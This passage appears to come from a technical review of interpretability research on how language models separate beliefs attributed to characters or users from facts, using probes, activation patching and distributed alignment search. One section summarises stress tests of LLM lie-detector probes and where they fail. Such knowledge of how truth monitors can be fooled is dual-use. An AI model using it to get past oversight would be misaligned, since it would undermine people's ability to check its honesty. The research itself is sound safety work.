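Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in this experiment may detect only whether the two labels in the text are the same word, although the experiment is often taken to show that probes can pick up a character's beliefs. A third possibility is that the probe tracks how expected the last word is, since Alice's answer is the most likely way to finish "I think it is" if everybody copies her. Prompts that said "Alice doubts that it is positive" would help separate these explanations, because her opinion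 would no longer match the word in the text.

### Removing Alice from the activations

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why normalisation doesn't remove Alice's opinion and propose a fix. Both texts in a pair contain the same sentence about Alice, so her opinion should cancel out when the probe compares them. But the final label matches her opinion in only one of them. If the model encodes whether the two match, a probe that reads this will be consistent and confident.

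Their fix, cluster normalisation, changes the third step of CCS. It averages the two activations in each pair, which cancels the difference between the answers, and then clusters pairs with similar averages. If this works as intended, one group contains the prompts in which Alice says "positive" and another those in which she says "negative". It then normalises each group separately. In the first group, every text that ends in "positive" agrees with Alice, so subtracting the average of those texts removes the agreement. The review's sentiment remains because it varies within each group.

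They tested this on Mistral-7B with CCS and a simpler method. The simpler method takes the difference between the activations in each pair, then splits the pairs along the direction in which these differences vary most. The table gives accuracy on the real sentiment of the review.

| Distraction | Method | Standard normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
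| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | Simpler method | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | Simpler method | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

With Alice's opinion, the repair closes about 70% of the gap between CCS and the probe trained with labels, but it does almost nothing for the simpler method.

Laurito and colleagues also found a weaker Alice effect than Farquhar and colleagues did. Under standard normalisation, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B scored at chance on the reviews, but only a few had learned Alice's opinion, and the rest had learned something else. In other models, her opinion was often a distraction, though less than in the original study. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result about companies on any of the three models they tried.

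Cluster normalisation does not distinguish a model's own knowledge from a simulated character's, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge. When a prompt asked for the answers of a careful Professor Smith, the simpler method's accuracy on tricky factual claims rose from 0.66 to 0.79, with or without cluster normalisation. But accuracy was also 0.79 when the prompt kept the instruction to be careful but omitted the professor, so this test is better evidence about the effect of instructions than of characters. The probe trained with labels scored 0.81 in every case.

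### Readings that depend on earlier sentences

Farquhar and colleagues tested probes that learn without labels. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, also tested supervised probes and asked how an earlier sentence (the premise) changes a probe's reading of a later one (the hypothesis). For example, the premise might be "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and the hypothesis "The Australian parliament sits in Sydney". Their prompts used school science questions, and each prompt called the premise either correct or incorrect.

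The table shows average readings for the hypothesis in Llama 2 7B, taken with a supervised probe trained on prompts without premises.

| Relation to the premise | Premise called correct | Premise called incorrect | No premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis follows from it | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Hypothesis conflicts with it | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The probe therefore measures something like "true, given what the prompt has said so far", although it was trained without premises. Calling a premise incorrect weakens its effect on the probe's output but doesn't reverse it, perhaps because mentioning a claim has an effect whatever the prompt says about it. Alternatively, the model may still rely on what it learned in training, since most of the premises were true facts that the prompt wrongly called incorrect.

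The researchers also replaced the premises with unrelated sentences or random characters, neither of which should affect the reading. For this probe, an unrelated sentence moved the reading about 0.9 times as far as the real premise did, and random characters about 1.04 times as far. This comparison ignores direction, so it includes random variation as well as consistent shifts, and the real premises did move readings in the right direction on average. Still, a change in one sentence's score after adding "Ada believes that" would not by itself show that the probe responds to the attribution. Training with premises reduced both ratios to between 0.5 and 0.6.

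Instruction tuning also made probe readings in the later layers of OLMo 7B depend more on whether the prompt called the premise correct or incorrect. Schouten and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when they conflict with its own assessment. They used unattributed assertions to avoid picking up named people's beliefs, so the study doesn't test how a model treats an opinion attributed to someone like Ada.

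A probe's reading can also follow the model's answer during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answer, then applied it unchanged after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with the answer the model ended up with. If Ada's objection made this model switch from Canberra to Sydney, the probe's reading would probably switch too.

### One probe for the character, one for the facts

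Researchers can also train one probe on what a character believes and another on what is true. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, did this with stories about characters such as Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A colleague swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or does not. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" follows each story. If Noor missed the swap, she believes this statement even though it is false.

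Because each story appears in both versions, the label for the facts and the label for Noor's belief don't always agree. A probe on true and false capital cities could not separate the two. The researchers trained probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, at the last token. Many heads predicted the facts well. Most heads were at chance on Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. For some heads, a third kind of probe could predict both labels at once from that head alone.

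Zhu and colleagues describe the facts label as the model's own belief. That is too strong for the milk story, because the label records what a reader who knows the whole story should conclude. A model that reads a story in which Sydney is the capital of Australia could form the same kind of representation without believing it.

High accuracy can also come from the probe rather than the model, since a probe with thousands of parameters may find a pattern that fits a small set of stories. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, checked for this in 12 models from the Pythia and Llama 2 families. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to chance, so the probes were not simply memorising. When they reduced the activations to a few main components, the probes kept most of their accuracy.

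Probes could usually decode the facts from the first layers onward, but the character's belief only from the middle layers. Accuracy rose with model size and with fine-tuning, which helped small models most. This order makes sense because Noor's belief depends on both where the milk is and what she saw.

Bortoletto and colleagues then changed the prompts without changing the story. They added ten random tokens, inserted a statement from a different story, specified that the question was about the end of the story, or stated the character's initial belief. They expected the first two changes to lower accuracy and the other two to raise it. Changes that should have been neutral could lower accuracy on the character's belief. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the representation of the facts as rather stable and that of other people's beliefs as sensitive to the prompt.

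In the milk stories, the belief label follows from whether the statement is true and whether the text says that Noor saw the swap. Shuffling the labels can't show whether the model combines these two facts to represent what Noor believes, or whether the probe has found a useful feature of the wording. A sentence like "Ada believes that Sydney is the capital" is easier for a model because it states the belief, but its results are harder for a researcher to interpret because a probe could get the right answer from the word "believes".

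### The user's belief after a change of subject

Kamdar (2025), in the blog post *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, studied users instead of characters. The study used 121 claims, many of them popular misconceptions such as the Great Wall being visible from space. GPT-5 mini played a user who believed the claim, disbelieved it or was unsure, and Kamdar avoided plain statements such as "I believe that p". In some conversations, the user then talked about other things for three to six turns before returning to the subject with a neutral question. Kamdar trained one probe on the truth of the claim and another on the user's belief, tested both on claims left out of training, and compared them with a classifier that saw only the words of the text.

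| What the classifier predicts | Right after the user's first message | After the change of subject |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the claim: probe | 80.2% | 78.3% |
| Truth of the claim: words only | 58.8% | 54.5% |
| User's belief: probe | 93.1% | 81.7% |
| User's belief: words only | 86.4% | 57.9% |

The words alone gave 86.4%, which makes the 93.1% less impressive. The result after the change of subject is better evidence that the activations of Qwen3-8B carry the user's belief.

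Kamdar then blocked attention from the last token to the part of the first message that revealed the belief, and retrained the probes. Accuracy on the user's belief dropped to 38–40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options, while accuracy on the truth of the claim stayed above 80%. So the model seems to look up the user's belief in the conversation when it is needed, while it can recall from training that Canberra is the capital. The result comes from one small model and simulated users.

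### Truth probes on attributed claims

A direct test for the Ada sentence would vary the truth of the clause and Ada's opinion independently. The table shows the score each sentence would get, depending on what the probe reads.

| Sentence | Truth of the clause | Ada's opinion | Whether Ada is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada believes that Canberra is the capital | high | high | high |
| Ada believes that Sydney is the capital | low | high | low |
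| Ada denies that Canberra is the capital | high | low | low |
| Ada denies that Sydney is the capital | low | low | high |

In the two "believes" sentences, the clause is true exactly when Ada is right, so the "denies" sentences are included to separate these two properties.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran something close to this. Their system prompts told a model to play a character with a private false belief, such as Nora, who believes that 7 × 6 = 13. The prompt added that she might or might not say so. The researchers then checked whether a probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. Their measure is the chance that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a complete reversal. A second test had the model play someone like a flat-earther and compared true and false answers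 under the same prompt. In a third, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction that the wrong answer followed. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Private false belief | Flat-earther and similar | Formatting conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.621 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.791 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
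| Chat replies, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 1.000 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first probe is the standard kind, trained on statements about cities and translations. Its score of 0.621 could mean that Nora's opinion affects the probe's reading, but part of the problem is format, since training on chat replies raised the score to 0.791. More worryingly, the last column shows that the first two probes ranked a wrong answer in the requested brackets above a right answer in the wrong brackets, so they had partly learned whether an answer obeys instructions.

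The third probe did better because its training data included true answers that disobeyed an instruction. But doing well on these tests doesn't guarantee doing well on others. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe from earlier work that uses the question "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on the private-belief and formatting tests but scored 0.171 on the flat-earther test. Probes might also handle Nora, a role the model plays, differently from Ada, somebody the model reads about.

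Playing a role seems to change truth-probe readings only a little. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and tested falsehoods the figures would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through an ether. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play the figures raised the scores of these falsehoods by only 0.05.

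After that training, however, these falsehoods scored 0.43, so most of the increase in their scores must have been there before the role-play began. This is probably because many books state as true what educated people once believed. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. If so, it may score "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a common mistake, higher than "Perth is the capital of Australia", even when neither sentence mentions Ada.

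The position of the claim also matters. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes trained on single statements worked on short conversations that ended with a falsehood but did very badly when more conversation followed it. Ending every prompt with a fixed request to look for lies helped a lot, and even an irrelevant request to count letters helped somewhat. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also found that telling a model to assess truth changes the direction a probe learns. A probe that fails on "Sydney is the capital of Australia, Ada believes" may therefore fail because two words follow the claim, not because those words report an opinion.

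### Information that the model may not use

A model may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. Probes on some of Mistral-7B's attention heads predicted a character's belief with over 80% accuracy. But when Zhu and colleagues asked the model to choose which of two options the character believed, it was right 95% of the time when the belief was true and 33% of the time when it was false. When the belief was false, the model mostly chose the option that matched the facts.

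Kamdar pushed the activations along the direction that separated users who believed a claim from users who did not, but this had no reliable effect on the replies. The direction also differed a lot from one claim to the next, so the probe may have found a pattern that the model does not use, or the push may have been too crude.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that a below-chance probe score does not by itself show that a model has lost track of the truth. When researchers train a probe only on truthful contexts, the correct answer matches the model's output, so the probe may have learned to track either one. If a probe gives the wrong score to "Ada believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia", the model might still answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital, and the probe might need retraining on attributed claims.

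In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) call a representation belief-like only if it is accurate, affects what the model does, is coherent, and works across subjects. In their larger models, changing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed behaviour. Their abstract reports this result for truth, not for whose opinion a sentence reports. For opinions, the evidence comes from interventions such as those in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, which change the activations and check whether the model's answer about the person changes separately from its answer about the world.

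## How a model separates a stated belief from reality

Suppose a prompt reads, "Ada believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In reality the capital is Canberra." A capable model answers "Sydney" to a question about Ada's belief and "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital. Using probes, Zhu et al. and Bortoletto et al. found that a model's activations can contain both what a character believes and what is true, but probes don't show how the model picks the right city for each question.

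The model might store each city with a tag for whose view it is, so that its internal code for "Sydney, according to Ada" differs from its code for "Sydney, in fact". Or it might store the two cities without tags and use the question to select which one to output. A researcher can test these hypotheses by overwriting part of the model's activations. If the cities carry tags, the part that controls the answer about Ada should have little effect on the answer about Australia, whereas without tags the same part should control both answers.

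### Copying activations from one prompt to another

Researchers can run this kind of test with an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, such as "Ada believes that Sydney is the capital" and "Ada believes that Perth is the capital". They save the activations from the Perth prompt at one layer and one token, then run the Sydney prompt again with the saved activations in the same place. If the model's answer about what Ada thinks changes from Sydney to Perth, the copied activations carried the information about the city. Unlike a probe, this test shows that the model's answer depends on that information.

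If the two prompts differ only in the city, a change in the model's answer to "Perth" could come from either a code for the city or a code for something else that leads to it, such as its position in the text. Good experiments therefore use pairs of prompts for which each hypothesis predicts a different answer.

### Looking back at what a character saw

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used such pairs to study beliefs that the model has to infer. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model then has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers worked mainly with Llama 3 70B and used 80 examples per experiment, all of which the model answered correctly. They propose that the model works as follows:

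1. It marks each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the jar and beer are "first", and Carla, the cup and coffee are "second".
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup next to the mark for coffee itself.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their marks to the last token of the prompt. Attention matches them with the marks stored at "coffee" and brings back coffee's own mark, "second".
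4. It then uses "second" to find the drink with that mark and brings back the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In each, the model keeps two copies of the same piece of information. One is an address, stored next to content the model may need later, and the other is a pointer, stored where the model needs that content.

The best evidence comes from an experiment with a second story, in which Carla's cup comes first and contains tea. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of this story into the original one. When they copied them from layer 56 or later, out of 80, the answer changed to "tea" in every case, so by then the model had already retrieved the drink. When they copied them from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The proposal predicts this surprising result, because the copied activations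 contain only the mark "first", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

The model needs another lookback when the story states that one character can see what the other does. It gives the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" its own mark, which it later uses to add what Carla did to what Bob believes. The researchers are less sure what information this step retrieves, since a story with only two characters can't settle it. The account would also apply if Ada had read an old map that showed Sydney as the capital and Ben had corrected the map after she left. To say what she thinks, the model would have to determine which version she saw.

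Marks based on order probably don't work as well in longer texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested models on lists of up to 20 pairs, such as people and the food they love. Order controlled the answer for pairs at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. There the models relied more on the words, looking up what went with "Ann" instead of what came seventh. When order did influence the answer, the model often chose a neighbouring item. In a long article that quotes twenty people, this could contribute to a model crediting Ada's opinion to whoever spoke just before her, though nobody has tested that.

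### Finding the directions that matter

Copying all the activations at a token replaces everything they encode, but to test the two hypotheses about Ada, researchers need to copy only the value. They can't do this by picking out a few neurons, because a network usually spreads one piece of information over many of them.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network. It takes two inputs, a and b, which are 1 for true and 0 for false, and should answer "yes" only if both are true. Its two neurons are

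n₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b and n₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b,

and it answers "yes" if n₁ + n₂ is greater than 1.8. It gets all four cases right. Suppose we want to change a from 0 to 1 when b is 1, which should change the answer from "no" to "yes". If we copy only n₁ from the run where both are true, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer is still "no". The value of a affects both neurons, so we have to copy along the direction (0.94, 0.34). That gives n₁ = 0.60 and n₂ = 1.28, a sum of 1.88, and the answer "yes".

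Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. If h is the activation vector of the prompt under study, h′ that of the other prompt, and the columns of R are a small set of perpendicular directions of length one, the intervention replaces h with

h + RRᵀ(h′ − h).

This swap copies whatever h′ contains along the directions in R and keeps everything else. The researchers write down what the model should answer after the swap if their hypothesis is right. They then adjust R, keeping the model's own parameters fixed, until the model gives that answer as often as possible. Finally, they measure how often the swap produces the predicted answer on new examples.

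Geiger and colleagues ran the search on a random network that did no better than chance at its task. The search achieved nothing when the hidden layers were small, but it could increasingly steer the network's answers as the layers grew far larger than the input. Language models have very large layers, so researchers also need to compare a high score with what random directions achieve.

### One slot for both answers

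Steele, Wen and Han applied the method to stated beliefs in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, a study of July 2026. Their basic prompt is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then has to continue one of three openings:

- "Anna thinks the cup is" (correct answer: blue)
- "In fact the cup is" (correct answer: red)
- "The cup is" (no frame given)

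The two statements appear in random order, so a model that repeats the last colour it read gets about half the answers wrong. Both colours are in the prompt, so copying a colour doesn't work either. Without examples, the base models failed the reality question because they favoured the most recent colour, so the researchers put a few solved examples before the prompt. The examples used other verbs and sentence patterns, so the models probably hadn't learned to copy from a particular kind of clause.

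The researchers trained one set of directions to change the answer about Anna, by copying from prompts with other colours, and then used the same directions on the question about reality. They measured the result as a share of the directions' effect on the answer they were trained for, after allowing for the effect of random directions:

transfer = (effect on the other question − random effect) / (effect on their own question − random effect).

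Transfer would be close to 0 if the model stored "blue, according to Anna" in a separate code, and close to 1 if it stored only "blue". The table shows transfer averaged over both directions, next to the models' ordinary accuracy.

| Model | Correct about Anna | Correct about reality | Transfer between the two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 97% | 0.89 |
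| OLMo 2 7B | 90% | 97% | 0.87 |

Random directions gave about 0.03. In Qwen2.5 7B, transfer stayed between 0.80 and 0.97 at five layers from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the network. When the researchers replaced colours with materials in the 14B model, transfer was 0.94. They conclude that both answers rely on a common value slot, a small set of directions that holds the value without marking whose it is.

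The paper is not entirely clear about where the swaps took place. The results refer to the value token (the colour word in the prompt), but the methods section places the swaps "at the answer token". A swap at the last token, late in the network, could replace the colour the model is about to output, which would change both answers equally however the model had stored the colours. The results from the earlier layers make this less likely to be the whole explanation.

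The same slot seems to hold beliefs that the model infers. In another set of prompts, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Changing whom Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. When the prompt stated a belief, adding a sentence about what the person saw left the answer unchanged in at least 95% of cases. Yet in the models without instruction tuning, directions trained on one kind of belief controlled answers about the other with a transfer of 0.74 to 0.97. Steele and colleagues therefore see the lookback as one way to fill the slot, and a sentence such as "Ada believes that Sydney is the capital" as a more direct way. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, directions trained on stated beliefs had a transfer of only 0.47 to inferred ones.

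Later evidence can override a stated belief. When GPT-4o mini read that a person believed a cup was one colour and then saw it being painted another, it reported the new colour as the person's belief 91% of the time. When the person did not see it being painted, the model kept the stated belief 84% of the time. The test measured only the model's answers, so it doesn't show how the new colour replaces the old one in the model's internal record of the belief.

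### A switch at the question

If the slot doesn't record whose colour it holds, something else must select the colour. Steele and colleagues looked for it at the last token of the question. They wrote a second prompt about a different object and colour, such as one saying that somebody believes a plate is green. They then copied a few directions from the last token of this prompt into the last token of "The cup is", which the model would normally complete with "red".

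| What the copied directions carry | Completion of "The cup is" |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | red |
| The colour from the other prompt | green |
| An instruction to report a belief | blue |

In every case, the model answered with the colour Anna believed the object to be, "blue" in this example. Directions copied from a prompt about reality had the opposite effect, changing an answer about Anna's belief from "blue" to "red". The model never answered with the other object's colour. The researchers call this set of directions a router because it determines which value the model reads out but does not supply the value.

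There seem to be separate routers for belief and for reality. When the researchers used either router in place of the other, it had at most 0.16 of the right router's effect in Qwen2.5 14B, and at most 0.01 in Mistral and OLMo 2. The highest figure in their detailed results is 0.20, for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B. All of these are below 0.30, the limit the researchers set before testing the models from other families. The two sets of directions are also nearly perpendicular.

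In the Ada example, the model would store "Sydney" and "Canberra" in the same kind of slot, and the question "What does Ada think?" would set the router to her belief. The model might answer wrongly because it stored the wrong city, or because it stored both cities correctly but read out the wrong one. The second error would look like the familiar failure in belief confirmation.

A router trained on questions with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it doesn't just detect the word "believes". The other prompt's colour appeared in at most 1.4% of answers. This test used only the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B. All three expressions mean that somebody holds a belief, so "claims", which doesn't, would be a more demanding test. A factive verb would also be worth testing, since "Ada knows that Sydney is the capital" contradicts the sentence that gives the real capital.

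The companion paper *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports that a shared router also handles fiction, counterfactuals and statements about the past.

### The default to reality

The third opening, "The cup is", could be completed with either the colour Anna believes the cup to be or its real colour. Every model gave the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases. Answering with the fact is the right default when a user asks "What is the capital of Australia?" after reading about Ada's mistake.

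The default causes errors when the question asks for a belief. Steele and colleagues gave models a nested question in which Ben wrongly thinks the cup is blue and Anna knows it is red. The models had to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". Qwen2.5 7B was right 9% of the time before instruction tuning and 94% afterwards. The untuned models mostly gave the real colour, so they did worse than random guessing between the two colours. When a prompt led them through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, they got nearly everything right, so they could evidently work out the nested belief but didn't do so without help. Longer chains remain difficult even for leading models. In You, Wang and colleagues' *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), the average accuracy of leading models fell from 73.5% on questions about one person's belief to 20.0% on fourth-order questions.

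Whether a model favors reality over a stated belief probably depends on whether the prompt states what is real, since models sometimes adopt a reported claim when nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

### Does the model normally use the router?

Directions that change an answer during a swap may play no part in the model's ordinary processing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a small network in which this happens. One neuron carries the input but doesn't affect the output, and another can affect the output but normally never changes. For example, suppose the input x sets the neurons to (x, 0, x), and the output is two times the second neuron plus the third. The output then normally depends only on the third neuron. But if we copy the value along the direction halfway between the first two neurons from a run with x = 1 to a run with x = 0, the neurons become (0.5,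 0.5, 0) and the output changes from 0 to 1. The swap changes the output by activating the second neuron, which is normally always 0, even though it seems to have found where the network stores x.

Steele and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing the router from ordinary runs, without copying anything from other prompts. The table shows accuracy before and after the removal.

| Model | Question | Accuracy before | After removing its router |
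|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Belief | 96% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Reality | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Belief | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reality | 77% | 2% |

Without the right router, the models tended to give the answer that belonged to the other frame. Removing the other router or random directions made little difference. This is good evidence that the router directions matter, but it's weaker than it looks, because removing a direction can destroy an answer even when the network doesn't normally use that direction. In the small network above, for example, removing the misleading direction from a run with x = 1 leaves the neurons at (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output drops from 1 to 0. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* suggests a stricter check, removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output and seeing whether the swap still works. In the small network, the swap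 would no longer work.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It compares directions found by distributed alignment search with copying all the activations at the same place. The learned directions had significantly more effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places, even though a direction is only part of what gets copied. In one example, copying everything at the verb of a film review moved the model's answer by 9% of the maximum that changing the input could achieve, and the learned direction moved it by 86%. Most of the excess came from the training objective, which rewards bigger effects. Steele and colleagues compare their results with random directions, a weaker standard, so their perfect success rates for the router probably overstate what it does in ordinary use. The contrast between slot and router is more secure, because the same kind of training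 produced both and only one worked for both questions.

### A probe that finds the frame and a slot that ignores it

One result seems to contradict the claim that the slot is untagged. Steele and colleagues trained a simple probe on Qwen2.5 7B's activations at the colour word to predict whether the word came from the statement about Anna's belief or the one about reality. The probe was right every time at every layer from 1 to 28, so the model does record, at the word "blue", that the colour is part of somebody's belief.

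The two findings could both be correct, because the two methods test for different things. The probe succeeds if the frame is anywhere in the thousands of numbers in the activations, while the search looks only for the few directions that control which colour the model outputs. Suppose, to simplify, that one number at the colour word stands for the colour and another for the frame. A probe can read the frame from the second number, while a swap that copies only the first changes the colour whichever frame it belongs to. The probe's task may also have been easy, since "Anna believes" or "In reality" comes just before the colour and attention can carry those words forward from the first layer.

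The model may still use the frame information at the colour word. With two colours in the prompt, a router set to "belief" needs a way to find Anna's colour instead of the real one, and a mark at the colour word is an obvious candidate. In Prakash and colleagues' terms, the frame could be part of the address, and the colour could be the content stored next to it. Steele and colleagues say that their router may be close to the pointer in a lookback, and that testing this would require interventions on the attention computation itself.

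So the experiments count against a strong version of the tag hypothesis, in which "blue, according to Anna" and "blue, in fact" have separate codes that don't interact. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which the model keeps a tag beside the value and uses the tag to find it.

### Limits of the cup experiments

The interventions cover models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and nearly all the prompts are about the colours of objects. Results are less stable at 7 billion. Qwen2.5 7B met the researchers' accuracy requirement for both questions on only one of five samples of test prompts, while the 14B model met it on all five. Transfer in the 7B model still stayed between 0.81 and 0.92 on every sample.

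One control failed in the Qwen models. If the belief router only selects the frame, copying it into a question that already asks for a belief should change nothing, but doing so disrupted some answers. Steele and colleagues think this happened because the copied activations were slightly unlike those the model normally produces in such questions. In Mistral the test was inconclusive, since the router preserved 67% of the answers and random directions preserved 63%. The copied directions may therefore carry more than a choice of frame.

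The prompts always attribute the belief to a named person, so the study doesn't test whether "I believe that the cup is blue" uses the same router. Models have the most trouble confirming a belief when it is the user's own. If the same router handles these beliefs, it could be set to reality when a model focuses on a user's false claim and then denies that the user believes it.

The most important limit of the Ada sentence is that the prompt supplies both colours. The model can't have learned the colour of Anna's cup in training, so it has nothing to recall. By contrast, in a sentence about the capital of Australia, the model has to compare Ada's answer in the prompt with the one it learned in training.

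### When the model already knows the answer

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a system of AI agents that designs and runs experiments on other models, with people setting its goals. In one case study, a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. The model then completes a sentence either about reality, where the right answer is New Jersey, or about what James thinks, where it is Los Angeles. The study used 227 facts, some of them geographical, and counted an answer as correct if the model gave it a higher probability than the alternative.

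In Pythia 1B, a small open model, different attention heads mattered for the two questions. The table shows the effect of switching them off.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy on what the person believes | Accuracy on reality |
|---|---|---|
| One head in layer 4 | 86% before, 34% after | 71% after |
| Three heads in layers 7 to 12 | 100% after | 78% before, 21% after |

There were only two possible answers, so 21% means that the model mostly gave James's city when asked about reality. Its predictions on ordinary text were about as good as before, and switching off random heads made little difference. The separation was less tidy in larger models. In Pythia 2.8B, 25 heads contributed to keeping the facts.

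This looks like a division between belief and reality, but it could also be one between copying and remembering. The right answer to the question about James is the only city in the prompt, while the answer to the question about reality has to come from training. A head that copies cities from the prompt would help with the first question and hurt the second, even if it had nothing to do with belief. The cup prompts avoid this problem by containing both colours. A test could combine the two designs by adding that Ben believes the capital is Perth. Copying cities would then not be enough to select Ada's answer over Ben's.

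The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise which kind of question the model was answering and to amplify the matching attention heads. This raised overall accuracy by 15.3 points in Pythia 410M, 8.8 in Pythia 1B and 3.5 in Pythia 2.8B, much more than adding a hint to the prompt did. In one example, the speaker wrongly believes that hydrogen has atomic number 3, and the prompt asks what the speaker thinks. The model answered 1, the true atomic number, before the intervention and 3 after it. Models make a similar error when asked to confirm a first-person belief, so a similar intervention might help there too, at least in small models.

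The study also tested larger commercial models, but only on their answers, since outsiders can't examine their activations. On multiple-choice questions about facts that the models had answered reliably, GPT-5.4 was right about reality every time but reported the stated belief only 49% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported it 55% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69%. All three rates are well below the 95% that newer models reached in KaBLE when James or Mary held a false belief. The two tests differ in format, and Wang, Fang and colleagues describe theirs as a stress test, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The results do show that a model can be almost perfect at answering questions about reality when somebody holds a false belief, yet still be bad at reporting that belief.
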